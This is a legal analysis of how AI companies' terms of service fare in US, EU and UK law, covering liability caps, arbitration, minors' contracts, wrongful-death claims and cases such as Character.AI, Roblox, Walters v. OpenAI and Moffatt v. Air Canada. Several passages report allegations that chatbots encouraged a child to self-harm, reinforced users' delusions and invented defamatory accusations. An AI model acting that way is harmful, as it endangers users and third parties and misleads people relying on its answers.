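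Gross negligence is more serious than an ordinary mistake but less serious than deliberate harm. California courts define it as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the state's Supreme Court held that a release generally cannot excuse gross negligence. Courts in several other states also refuse to enforce limits on liability for gross or willful misconduct.

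These exceptions give an injured user a reason to look for evidence of what the AI company knew. An occasional wrong answer suggests ordinary negligence at most. If the company released a model without safeguards after its own tests showed that the model encouraged self-harm, the user could argue gross negligence, and the cap would probably not apply. But proving this requires internal documents, which the user can usually obtain only after the case gets past its early stages.

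The meaning of "willful injury" is less clear. The court in *New England* assumed, without deciding, that VanLaw's alleged conduct qualified. Steptoe's *State Supreme Court Year in Review* (2025) notes that whether every intentional wrong qualifies remains unresolved. Most AI harms differ from VanLaw's alleged conduct because the company does not want the particular victim to be hurt. A claimant would have to argue that releasing a product with a known and serious danger was close enough to intent, or else argue gross negligence.

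The words "violation of law" may matter more to AI users in practice. Section 1668 covers statutory violations even when they are careless. In *Health Net v. Department of Health Services* (2003), a California appeals court applied it to a clause that excluded all damages for breaking a state statute. So if a legislature gives users a right to damages, a company's terms cannot simply remove it. For example, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots lets people sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them, ten times the usual minimum cap.

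Some European countries draw a similar line. Germany's Civil Code voids standard terms that exclude liability for intentional or grossly negligent harm, or for negligent injury to life, body or health.

### Defective software in Europe

Someone who brings a product liability claim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. EU law has imposed this liability since 1985 and already barred companies from contracting out of it, but it was unclear whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles this by including software in the definition. It also covers products supplied free of charge.

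The European Union names AI systems in the recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, and states there that it makes no difference whether software runs on a device or in the cloud. An AI provider counts as a manufacturer, and Article 15 prevents any contract from limiting or excluding its liability to the injured person. The manufacturer also cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable danger, because a warning does not make a defective product safe.

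Other provisions make claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the technology still makes the claim excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to rebut the presumption. The company also remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce.

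The protection has limits that companies could not have obtained by contract. It covers only these losses:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property other than the defective product itself, unless the owner used it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for professional purposes

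The directive does not cover purely economic loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, although victims may have claims under other laws. The subscriber who lost $8,000 by leaving her lease early would get nothing under it. If Claude, acting as an agent, wiped the only copy of her family photos, she could claim the cost of recovering them. She couldn't claim for financial records she kept for freelance work, even if she also used them privately.

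The directive also excludes information, which its recitals say is not a product. The Court of Justice had already reached that position in *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), after an Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, and the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the company could argue that the answer was information, while the injured user could argue that the software malfunctioned by producing it. The user's argument seems better, since no editor wrote the sentence and the directive is meant to cover AI systems, but the text does not settle the question.

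The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones. A chatbot already offered in Europe before that date does not automatically come under the new rules, but a substantial modification, including one made through an update, can bring it under them. A newly released model probably counts as a new product. Companies may therefore dispute which version of a model caused an injury and when they first released it. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

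Britain has not adopted the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 also bars contracts from excluding liability, but the Act applies to goods, and it remains doubtful whether software supplied online counts as goods.

### Purely financial loss

Most losses from a chatbot's ordinary mistakes are financial, and US law gives customers limited help with these even when the terms don't limit liability. Under the economic loss rule, a party to a contract generally cannot sue for negligence over a loss that amounts to a disappointing product or a broken promise. The subscriber with the lease could try to claim negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that people justifiably rely on. Anthropic would reply that she had promised to confirm the chatbot's answer independently, which makes her reliance harder to justify.

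That leaves a claim for breach of contract. Liu said that section 1668 does not prevent parties from limiting liability for a pure breach, even an intentional one. Courts judge such limits by ordinary contract principles, mainly unconscionability. In *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems* (2012), a California appeals court upheld a clause that excluded lost profits and consequential damages in a testing contract between two businesses. A consumer who accepted a standard form has a better argument, particularly since her own duty to indemnify the company has no cap. The company would point to the low price, its open warnings about errors and the availability of other chatbots. Those are respectable reasons, and I expect a US court would uphold the cap for an ordinary error more often than not.

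European consumers have stronger protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair, and does not bind the consumer, if it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment, contrary to good faith. In *Aziz* (2013), the Court of Justice told judges to compare the consumer's position with what national law would provide without the term, and to ask whether a business dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to it in individual negotiations. That question is close to Llewellyn's idea that customers trust the small print to contain nothing outrageous, but European judges ask it directly.

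The annex also lists terms that "inappropriately" limit a consumer's rights when a business performs badly, so it does not rule out every cap. A modest limit on indirect losses might be allowed, but excluding all damages, including direct ones, probably would not be. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the six services' terms are likely to be imbalanced and contrary to good faith, and therefore potentially unfair. No court has adopted their argument, but earlier work they cite, by Loos and Luzak, reached a similar view of the terms of Google, Facebook and Twitter.

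A company also risks more by using an unfair term in the EU than in California. California judges may narrow an unconscionable clause or cut out the unfair part. The Court of Justice held in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) that EU judges may not rewrite an unfair term into a milder one, because that would weaken the deterrent against using such terms. If a €100 cap is unfair, the company cannot ask the court to replace it with a €1,000 cap.

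"As is" clauses are even less effective. Directive 2019/770 requires digital services to have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect. Contracts cannot remove that requirement, and a company can depart from it on a particular point only if it specifically tells the consumer and the consumer expressly and separately accepts. The directive's remedies are repair, a lower price or an end to the contract, while national law governs compensation for further losses. A single wrong answer may not breach the standard, since people reasonably expect chatbots to make some mistakes.

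In Britain, section 62 of the Consumer Rights Act applies nearly the same fairness test as the EU directive. Other sections stop traders from excluding the basic quality standards for paid digital content, and from limiting liability for a careless service to less than the price the consumer paid. Beyond that, a limit on liability for financial loss has to pass the fairness test. A British consumer in the lease subscriber's position could therefore recover her subscription fees fairly easily, but would have to argue that the limit was unfair to recover the £6,000 or so she lost.

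### Why an arbitration clause can outlast a liability cap

US courts treat arbitration clauses differently from liability caps because Congress protected arbitration. Section 2 of the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes agreements to arbitrate enforceable except on grounds that would defeat any contract. No federal statute gives liability caps comparable protection, so states can void them.

In the leading case, AT&T charged Vincent and Liza Concepcion $30.22 in sales tax on the full value of phones it had advertised as free with its service. They joined a class action, but AT&T's contract required individual arbitration. At the time, California courts would have refused to enforce that requirement under *Discover Bank* (2005), which treated class action bans in standard consumer contracts as unconscionable when a company had allegedly cheated many people out of small sums.

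In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the federal Act overrides the California rule. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that class procedures make arbitration slower, costlier and more formal, so a state that requires them interferes with what Congress meant to protect. He also relied on the generosity of AT&T's clause, under which the company paid the costs of reasonable claims and promised at least $7,500 to customers who won more than its last settlement offer. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, asked what rational lawyer would take a case for the possibility of fees from a $30.22 claim.

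Two later decisions extended the point. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), merchants brought antitrust claims that would have required an expert report costing several hundred thousand dollars or more, though none of them could recover more than $38,549. The Court still held them to individual arbitration, reasoning that they kept the right to bring a claim even if proving it cost more than they could recover. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), it rejected a West Virginia rule against enforcing arbitration agreements for injuries and deaths in nursing homes. A state can therefore void a clause that excuses a company from liability for a death but may still have to enforce one that sends the family's claim to arbitration.

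The two kinds of clause affect different claims. Take a subscriber who has paid $20 a month for six months, and a lawyer who would work for a third of the award:

| Loss | What a $120 cap leaves | Lawyer's share of full recovery | Effect of individual arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 in wrongful charges | $90 | $30 | Hardly anyone claims |
| $8,000 lease penalty | $120, if the cap holds | $2,667 | Too small for most lawyers |
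| $2 million injury | $2 million, if the cap is void | $666,667 | Worth pursuing, without a jury |

The arbitration clause does little to reduce the largest claims, but it can greatly reduce what the company pays on small claims that the cap doesn't affect. Suppose 100,000 subscribers each lose $90. A successful class action could cost the company $9 million. If instead one subscriber in a thousand goes to arbitration and wins, the awards total $9,000.

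Lawyers have responded by filing thousands of arbitration demands at once, since the company often owes a fee for each. OpenAI limits that pressure by having the arbitration firm hear similar claims in groups. OpenAI users can also go to small claims court, which in California handles individuals' claims of up to $12,500. That would suit the user in the lease case well, although she would have to argue against the liability cap without much help.

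Arbitration can also make the rules on liability caps less effective. An arbitrator should apply section 1668 as a judge would, but courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, which usually do not include a simple mistake of law. An award that wrongly upheld a cap might therefore stand.

The Federal Arbitration Act's protection of arbitration clauses has exceptions. Courts can still strike out a clause for ordinary unconscionability, as the trial judge partly did in the Tile case. Since 2022, a federal statute has let people with sexual assault or harassment claims refuse arbitration they agreed to in advance. The Act also does not protect a class action waiver that is separate from any arbitration agreement, such as the one in SpaceXSI's terms that applies when a dispute stays in court.

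European consumers seldom face this problem. The annex to the Unfair Contract Terms Directive lists clauses that hinder consumers from taking legal action among those that may be unfair. Under a 2013 directive, consumers are not bound by an agreement to use out-of-court procedures if they made it before the dispute arose and it removes their access to the courts. In Britain, an arbitration clause is automatically unfair for consumer claims of up to £5,000.

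### Bills against AI waivers

Congress could remove the difference between caps and arbitration clauses. The Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. Section 201 would prohibit AI developers and deployers from using terms that waive a right, rule out "any forum or procedure," or "unreasonably" limit liability for such harm, and would make those terms unenforceable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* confirms that the ban covers contracts with consumers and contracts between developers and deployers.

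Unlike the EU directive, the bill includes financial and reputational injury in its definition of harm. The subscriber with the lease could sue under it if she showed that Anthropic had failed to take reasonable care in designing Claude, and a $120 limit on an $8,000 loss would be hard to call reasonable. The word "unreasonably" would still let companies defend some caps, and courts would need years to work out which ones.

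The bill's wording is riskier on arbitration, which it never mentions. A clause requiring individual arbitration does rule out a forum and a procedure. But in *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause against consumers because Congress had not clearly addressed arbitration, even though the statute they sued under voided waivers of their rights. Hawley's other AI bill, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, avoids this problem by expressly invalidating advance arbitration agreements and class waivers for claims under it.

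Neither bill is law. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed that bill's status as introduced, and the bill will lapse if the current Congress ends in early January 2027 without passing it. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties, who never accepted the terms, to sue AI developers.

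Some academics want lawmakers to go further. Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied the terms of 100 generative AI services in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* and concluded that companies can use them to settle or sidestep legal questions before courts and legislatures reach them. Equitable Growth's summary of the study, *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework*, reports that Newman and Sawicki want policymakers to void some of the most one-sided clauses and make AI firms, instead of users, responsible for copyright infringement. Their strongest argument is that if arbitration clauses keep disputes out of public courts, judges get fewer chances to decide what AI companies owe.

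### Risks that terms can still place on the user

In the US, a company can still leave the user with most of the financial cost of ordinary mistakes, such as a bad answer about a lease, a wrong tax deadline or a business plan based on an invented statistic. It can also decline to promise that the service will always be available, or that next month's model will suit the user as well as this month's. Each of these losses is usually modest, though an $8,000 penalty is a lot for one person to pay.

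Terms can validly make users responsible for their own misconduct. If someone uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter and the victim sues the provider, an indemnity that recovers the provider's costs from the fraudster is fair under nearly any test. An indemnity that applies regardless of fault could also cover harm the provider caused. Under section 1668, a California court would probably not let a provider use one to recover the cost of its own willful wrongdoing, since that would be an indirect way of escaping responsibility.

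Companies most often test how much risk their terms can shift to users in copyright. Newman and Sawicki found that 69.8% of the terms they reviewed made users promise to pay when their use of the service led to copyright claims against the provider. They call these users "copyright crumple zones," after the parts of a car that absorb a crash. A person who asks for a picture of a famous cartoon character can foresee such a claim, but someone whose innocent request produces a near-copy cannot. US contract law has no general rule that separates the two, so the second user would have to argue that the clause is unconscionable.

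A duty to check outputs can reduce what a user recovers even where the company cannot exclude its liability. Courts in most US states lower an award when the injured person was partly at fault, and the EU's new directive lets courts do the same. Someone who ignores a clear warning beside a chatbot's answer and takes a dangerous dose of medicine on its advice may recover less. The warning is evidence of how sensibly the user behaved, so one shown with the answer should carry more weight than one in terms that almost nobody opens.

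## Are children, families and strangers bound?

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it or let someone else agree for them. The subscriber with the lease accepted Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic can at least invoke them. Many of the most serious claims against AI companies involve people in a different position, such as a boy who signed up at 15, the parents of a user who died, or a woman whose former boyfriend used a chatbot against her.

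US courts sometimes hold a non-signatory, someone who never accepted the contract, to its terms. This can happen when an agent accepted on that person's behalf, when the person claims benefits under the contract, or when the claim first belonged to someone who did accept. AI companies have used the third argument most directly, because a parent who sues for an injured child is pursuing the child's claim.

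### A child's right to cancel

In nearly every US state, a person under 18 who clicks "I agree" can later disaffirm, or cancel, the contract. California allows this until the person turns 18 and for a reasonable time afterwards. No special wording is necessary, and filing a lawsuit can be enough. If the disaffirmance succeeds, it cancels the whole contract, so the company loses its liability cap and indemnity as well as its arbitration clause.

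Children cannot cancel every contract. They generally have to pay a reasonable price for necessities such as food and shelter, and California does not let young performers cancel employment contracts that a court has approved. Neither exception fits a chatbot's terms, so companies rely instead on the principle that a child cannot keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its burdens. In *C.M.D. v. Facebook* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that children who kept using Facebook after they sued had not disaffirmed its terms.

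That principle makes sense for a teenager who wants to keep a game without paying for it. It is much harder to defend when the complaint is that the product was designed so that children could not stop using it, because continued use is then part of the alleged injury.

A child may also have to argue the point before an arbitrator. Many terms contain a delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration agreement is enforceable. In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated youth as a defense for the arbitrator to consider. In California, the result can depend on how the minor words the disaffirmance, which few teenagers would guess. In *J.R. v. Electronic Arts* (2024), where the minor had disaffirmed "any" contract with the company, a state appeals court let a judge decide. In a later federal case, *Williams*, the letter disaffirmed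 "all contracts," and the court sent the question to the arbitrator, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025).

### The Character.AI arbitration

In *Testimony of A.F*, A.F. (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 how these rules had worked for her family. She had sued Character.AI in Texas the previous December. She alleges that its chatbots encouraged her autistic son, J.F., to cut himself, sent him sexual messages and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. A second mother sued in the same case on behalf of B.R., an 11-year-old girl. No trial tested these allegations.

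In March 2025, Character.AI asked the court to send both children's claims to individual arbitration. J.F. had ticked a box accepting the terms in July 2023. B.R. had signed up in August 2024 through a screen with a notice of the terms beside the button. In its motion, which A.F. attached to her testimony, the company argued that the children's agreements governed because the mothers were suing only as representatives. It also argued that the arbitrator had to decide whether the children could cancel the agreements, because the mothers had challenged the agreements as a whole and not the delegation clause specifically.

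In case the judge disagreed, the company also argued that both children were still taking the benefits of the contract. Someone had used B.R.'s account on December 31, 2024, three weeks after the lawsuit began, and according to the complaint itself, J.F. would return to the app at his first chance. In a footnote, the company argued that addiction, if proved, would make no difference.

The parents replied that the clause was "buried" in the terms and unenforceable against children. But they agreed to let an arbitrator decide the question, complaining that the defendants' "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy left them no practical choice, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). A.F. testified that the company had made clear that a refusal would mean years of appeals. The threat was real because the Supreme Court's *Coinbase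 v. Bielski* (2023) requires a trial court to pause the case while a company appeals a refusal to compel arbitration.

MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Judge Roy Payne granted the requests of Character.AI, its two founders and Google, all defendants in the case. Google and the founders were not parties to the terms, but courts sometimes let outsiders enforce an arbitration clause when the claims against them are closely connected to claims against a company that is a party. Payne's written order was brief and referred to reasons he had given orally.

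A.F. said that the contract capped the company's liability at $100 and that the company refused to take part in the arbitration she filed to void the contract. In October, one of the two families reported a partial award in its favor. The arbitrator had found that the arbitration provision did not cover the claims of that family's child, and the judge let them return to court, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

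JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle the Texas case, along with suits in Florida, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the amounts. They agreed to settle before any court had ruled on the $100 cap, which would have been vulnerable in an injury case anyway. The arbitration clause delayed the case of the child who won the award by a little over seven months, counting from the company's motion.

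### Conflicting rulings on Roblox

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has generated many more rulings on the same questions. By June 2026 it faced more than 150 child-safety suits in a single federal proceeding and scores of others in state courts, according to Claims Journal's *Roblox Wants Deluge of Child Sex Abuse Cases Moved Out of Court* (2026). Most concern adults who allegedly used the platform to find and groom children. Roblox's terms require arbitration, and judges have disagreed about when that requirement applies:

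| Ruling | Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uhl*, federal, July 2025 | Roblox misled parents about safety | Court | No proof that the father agreed |
| San Mateo County, October 2025 | Sexual exploitation of a teenager | Court | Federal statute on sexual abuse claims |
| *Garcia*, federal, February 2026 | Secret collection of children's data | Arbitration | Parents opened accounts, and the child kept playing |
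| California state court, early 2026 | Grooming, kidnapping and assault of a 10-year-old | Court | Same federal statute |
| Los Angeles, August 2026 (tentative) | Game addiction, five suits | Arbitration in four | No proof in the fifth that a parent agreed |

Damien Uhl let his daughter use Roblox and register with his email address. Roblox produced records of more than 160 purchases on the account and argued that he had accepted its terms by buying its virtual currency, or by letting her buy it. In its *Order Denying Defendant Roblox Corporation's Renewed Motion to Compel Plaintiff Damien Uhl* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California noted that his declarations left about 130 of those purchases unexplained. But Roblox had the burden of proof and had not shown that he made any of them himself. He had told his children to ask before spending money online, so his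 daughter was not acting as his agent.

The judge added that Roblox had waived arbitration by first asking the court to dismiss the case on its merits. In September 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit agreed on the waiver, according to California Courts Newsroom's *9th Circuit says Roblox waived arbitration by litigating first* (2026).

The parents in *Garcia v. Roblox* had been more involved, downloading the app, opening their own accounts and supervising their daughter, R.G. The US District Court for the Central District of California (2026) accepted that she had signaled her wish to cancel by suing, but she kept playing until September 8, 2025. The judge held that the terms bound her up to that date, though she could ask to add claims about any later use.

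The judge's second reason was that R.G.'s parents had agreed to arbitrate, and the parent-child relationship made it fair to hold her to their agreement. This was meant to stop people from avoiding terms by having someone else open the account. But if a parent's click binds the child, the right to disaffirm is worth little in any family where a parent helped with registration. In the two cases, parents who set up accounts and supervised their child lost access to the court, while a father who could not say who had bought what kept it. Under *Garcia*, companies may gain more from asking a parent to approve a child's account than from the child's own click.

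The two state rulings on sexual abuse rely instead on a 2022 federal statute that lets people with sexual assault or harassment claims refuse arbitration. The statute grew out of concern about workplaces, but Field (2025) reports in *Roblox Can't Get Teen Grooming Suit Arbitrated* that Judge Nina Shapirshteyn, in the San Mateo case, held that it is not limited to them. That is the better reading, since the statute's operative words do not mention employment. The Capitol Forum's *Roblox* (2026) describes the second ruling, which applied the statute to both Roblox and the messaging app Discord.

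Claims Journal reports that Roblox and Discord are appealing such rulings, while Meta and Snap have chosen not to enforce their arbitration clauses against similar claims. It is less clear whether the statute would help a child like J.F. It covers conduct that amounts to sexual harassment or assault under existing law, and a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's messages can qualify when no person wrote them.

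### When a user dies

A death can give rise to two kinds of claim. A survival claim is the one the dead person could have brought, for example for medical bills or suffering before death, and it passes to the estate. A wrongful-death claim compensates relatives for their own losses, such as lost income and companionship. Fortune (2026) mentions a suit over a 23-year-old Texas graduate student whom ChatGPT allegedly goaded into ignoring his family. Because he was an adult, his estate can't cancel the terms on the basis of his age, but his parents can argue that their own losses are separate.

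The estate generally has no better rights than the user had, so if the user agreed to arbitrate, the survival claim (for harm the user suffered before death) goes to arbitration. A Texas appeals court held this in *In re Jindal Saw* (2008), which Character.AI cited in its motion, but let the relatives' wrongful-death claim stay in court. The Texas Supreme Court reversed the wrongful-death ruling in 2009, reasoning that relatives in Texas can sue only if the dead person could have.

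States disagree on whether relatives must arbitrate under an agreement they never made. Florida's highest court, like Texas, holds that they must. The highest courts of Illinois and Ohio, and an intermediate appeals court in Pennsylvania, treat the relatives' claim as their own and do not hold them to the agreement. California usually does the same, with an exception for medical malpractice. Under the same chatbot terms, a family could therefore have to arbitrate in one state but get a jury trial in another.

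A valid release can reach further than an arbitration clause. In *Eriksson v. Nunnink* (2015), a 17-year-old rider died in a fall during a competition after her mother had signed a form accepting the risks. The California appeals court accepted that the parents' claim was their own, but because of the form they had to prove that the girl's coach was grossly negligent, and they could not. An AI company might argue that "solely at your own risk" has the same effect. It would first have to show that a chatbot's terms can validly release it from liability for injury, which is doubtful. A liability cap should affect relatives' claims less, because it limits what the company owes its customer, and the relatives are claiming for their own losses.

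In Britain, relatives can likewise sue only if the dead person could have sued. But the Consumer Rights Act bans terms that exclude liability for negligent death, so the terms of service do not limit the relatives' claims.

### Strangers to the contract

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions that she was spying on him and had tried to poison him. No court has found that ChatGPT caused her death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, declined to pause a wrongful-death suit over a man's killing of his mother and himself while related state cases continued. The ruling concerned which courts should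 hear the claims, not whether they were true.

Adams had not accepted ChatGPT's terms in the conversations at issue, so her estate's claim for her death does not depend on them. The terms would be relevant to a claim against the same company on behalf of Soelberg's estate, because he was the user.

The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions, produced false clinical reports that he sent to her family and colleagues, and encouraged him to threaten her. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons," and a human reviewer restored it the next day. She says that she reported the abuse to OpenAI and that it did nothing. OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, 2026, when it first learned of the situation.

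Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a hearing on May 6 and to hand over the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Such temporary orders preserve safety while a case gets started, and this one did not decide which description of OpenAI's conduct was correct.

The liability cap does not bind strangers like Doe, but they cannot rely on the contract either. OpenAI's terms let it close an abuser's account but do not promise his victim that it will. She has to show that the company owed her a duty under general law, which is often hard. US courts do not usually hold people responsible for a third party's crimes unless they had a special relationship or contributed to the danger. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI made that kind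 of defense in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. If Doe can prove that she reported her stalker, the argument that OpenAI could not have known will be weaker against her.

### Sending the bill back to the user

Terms of service cannot take away a stranger's claim, but an indemnity like the one in Anthropic's US consumer terms lets the provider demand that the user reimburse it for what it paid the stranger. OpenAI requires an indemnity only from businesses and organizations, so it could not demand this of an individual like Doe's former boyfriend.

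Suppose a Claude user attacks a neighbor and a California jury awards the neighbor $5 million: $1 million for medical bills and lost wages, and $4 million for pain and other losses without a market price. The jury finds the user 75% at fault and Anthropic 25%. California makes each defendant pay only its own share of the $4 million, so Anthropic owes $1 million of it. If the user cannot pay, Anthropic may also have to cover all of the medical bills and lost wages, for a total of $2 million. Tort law therefore spares Anthropic $3 million even without its terms of service.

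Anthropic could then try to recover the $2 million from the user. Federal law generally lets an ordinary creditor take at most a quarter of a person's disposable wages. If the user takes home $4,000 a month, Anthropic could collect at most $12,000 a year, and repayment would take about 167 years before interest. The user may also be in prison and earning almost nothing. Home insurance usually excludes deliberate harm. Bankruptcy may cancel the debt, although debts for willful and malicious injury can survive it.

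The provider would also have to show that the indemnity covers the loss. California courts are reluctant to read an indemnity as covering the protected company's own active negligence unless the wording clearly does so, and part of the $2 million reflects Anthropic's own fault. A user who was under 18 could try to disaffirm the promise to indemnify altogether.

If the user has savings or a house, the victim probably wants them too and can sue the user directly. Every dollar the provider collected under its indemnity would be a dollar less for the victim. The indemnity is more useful against a wealthy user or a company, or as a threat that makes a user reluctant to help the victim's lawyers. Against most individuals, pursuing a claim would cost the provider more than it would bring in.

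## Have terms protected AI companies in court?

No AI company appears to have won a consumer case by enforcing its liability cap. Companies have used their terms in other ways, though, and judges test each use differently:

| How the company uses its terms | What it has to show | Whose claims it can affect | Effect if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a contract | The user agreed, and the law allows the clause | The user's, and sometimes the family's | Limits the award or moves the dispute |
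| As a warning | The user knew, or should have known, not to trust the output | Anyone whose claim depends on how the user understood it | Defeats or reduces the claim |
| As proof of misuse | The user did something the company had ruled out | Mainly the user's and the family's | Reduces the award or, rarely, ends the claim |

As contracts, the terms have had mixed results. xAI could not enforce its forum clause in *Skaggs* because of Grok's sign-up screens, while Character.AI's arbitration clause delayed one family's case for months. ChatGPT users alleged that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud, and a federal judge in California refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. All of these disputes were about where a case should be heard,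 and none produced a ruling on how much a company must pay.

### Warnings in *Walters* and *Moffatt*

A warning can help a company even against someone who never accepted its terms. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against Washington State's attorney general. It accurately summarized the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint, it replied that it could not open links. He tried again, and it produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

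In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and she found that a reader in the position of Riehl, the journalist who received the output, would not have. OpenAI's terms and notices on ChatGPT's screens warned that output might be wrong about real people and that users should check it. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it, and he knew from experience that it sometimes invented things.

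The reply about the link was surely the best of these warnings, because it concerned the document Riehl wanted summarized, while the sentence in the terms covered every ChatGPT answer.

Cason had other reasons for ruling against Walters, and each would have defeated all or much of his claim even without a disclaimer. He had no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable company, and she refused to treat releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes as negligence in itself. She also considered him a public figure, so he had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. He conceded that he had suffered no losses, and he had never asked for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a claim for punitive damages.

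*Walters* gives disclaimers only modest support, because the one person who read the accusation doubted it and checked. If an employer had asked ChatGPT about Walters, believed the answer and turned him down for a job, a general notice that chatbots make mistakes would not have been enough to show the employer that this accusation was false.

A German court has been less forgiving. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI over Grok's false statement that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The order is not a final judgment, but it shows that a chatbot's general reputation for error may do little to protect a company when the chatbot makes a specific false claim in public.

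A deployer has even less room to argue that customers should distrust its chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to give him the refund, so he filed a claim with British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

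In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link its chatbot gave him. It also denied responsibility for what the chatbot had told him, which the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Rivers rejected both arguments. He found that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had also referred to its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but could not rely on those terms because it had not given the tribunal the relevant part.

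Neither decision binds other courts, but the two are consistent if judged by what each reader had been led to expect. Riehl was using a general chatbot that had just replied that it could not read the document, while Moffatt was asking an airline about its own fares.

### Advice that the policy restricts and ChatGPT gives

General chatbots also answer questions on which people expect competent help. On October 29, 2025, OpenAI changed its usage policies to prohibit individually tailored advice in licensed fields, such as law and medicine, unless a qualified professional is suitably involved. An earlier version similarly restricted developers who built products on OpenAI's models. Some lawyers celebrated the new wording as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT, but Bloomberg Government reported that ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health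 AI team, wrote that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice and would continue to help people understand legal and health information.

It is unclear whom the rule restricts. The natural reading is that it covers people who provide advice to others, such as the owner of an app that tells patients what dose to take, and not a person asking about her own lease. But Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, interpreted it as an attempt to shift responsibility to the user. If she is right, OpenAI forbids one of the most common uses of its product. The company has publicized how many people ask ChatGPT about health, so it would have difficulty arguing that it didn't expect such questions.

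The wording may still help OpenAI in some cases. A malpractice claim requires something like an agreement to give professional advice, and Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, thinks OpenAI's statement to the contrary makes such a claim harder to bring. Oliver Roberts, the lawyer who doubted the rewording would suffice, thinks OpenAI could countersue a user who accused it of malpractice. He expects the policy to mainly hurt people who represent themselves in court, because they will keep using ChatGPT for legal advice anyway.

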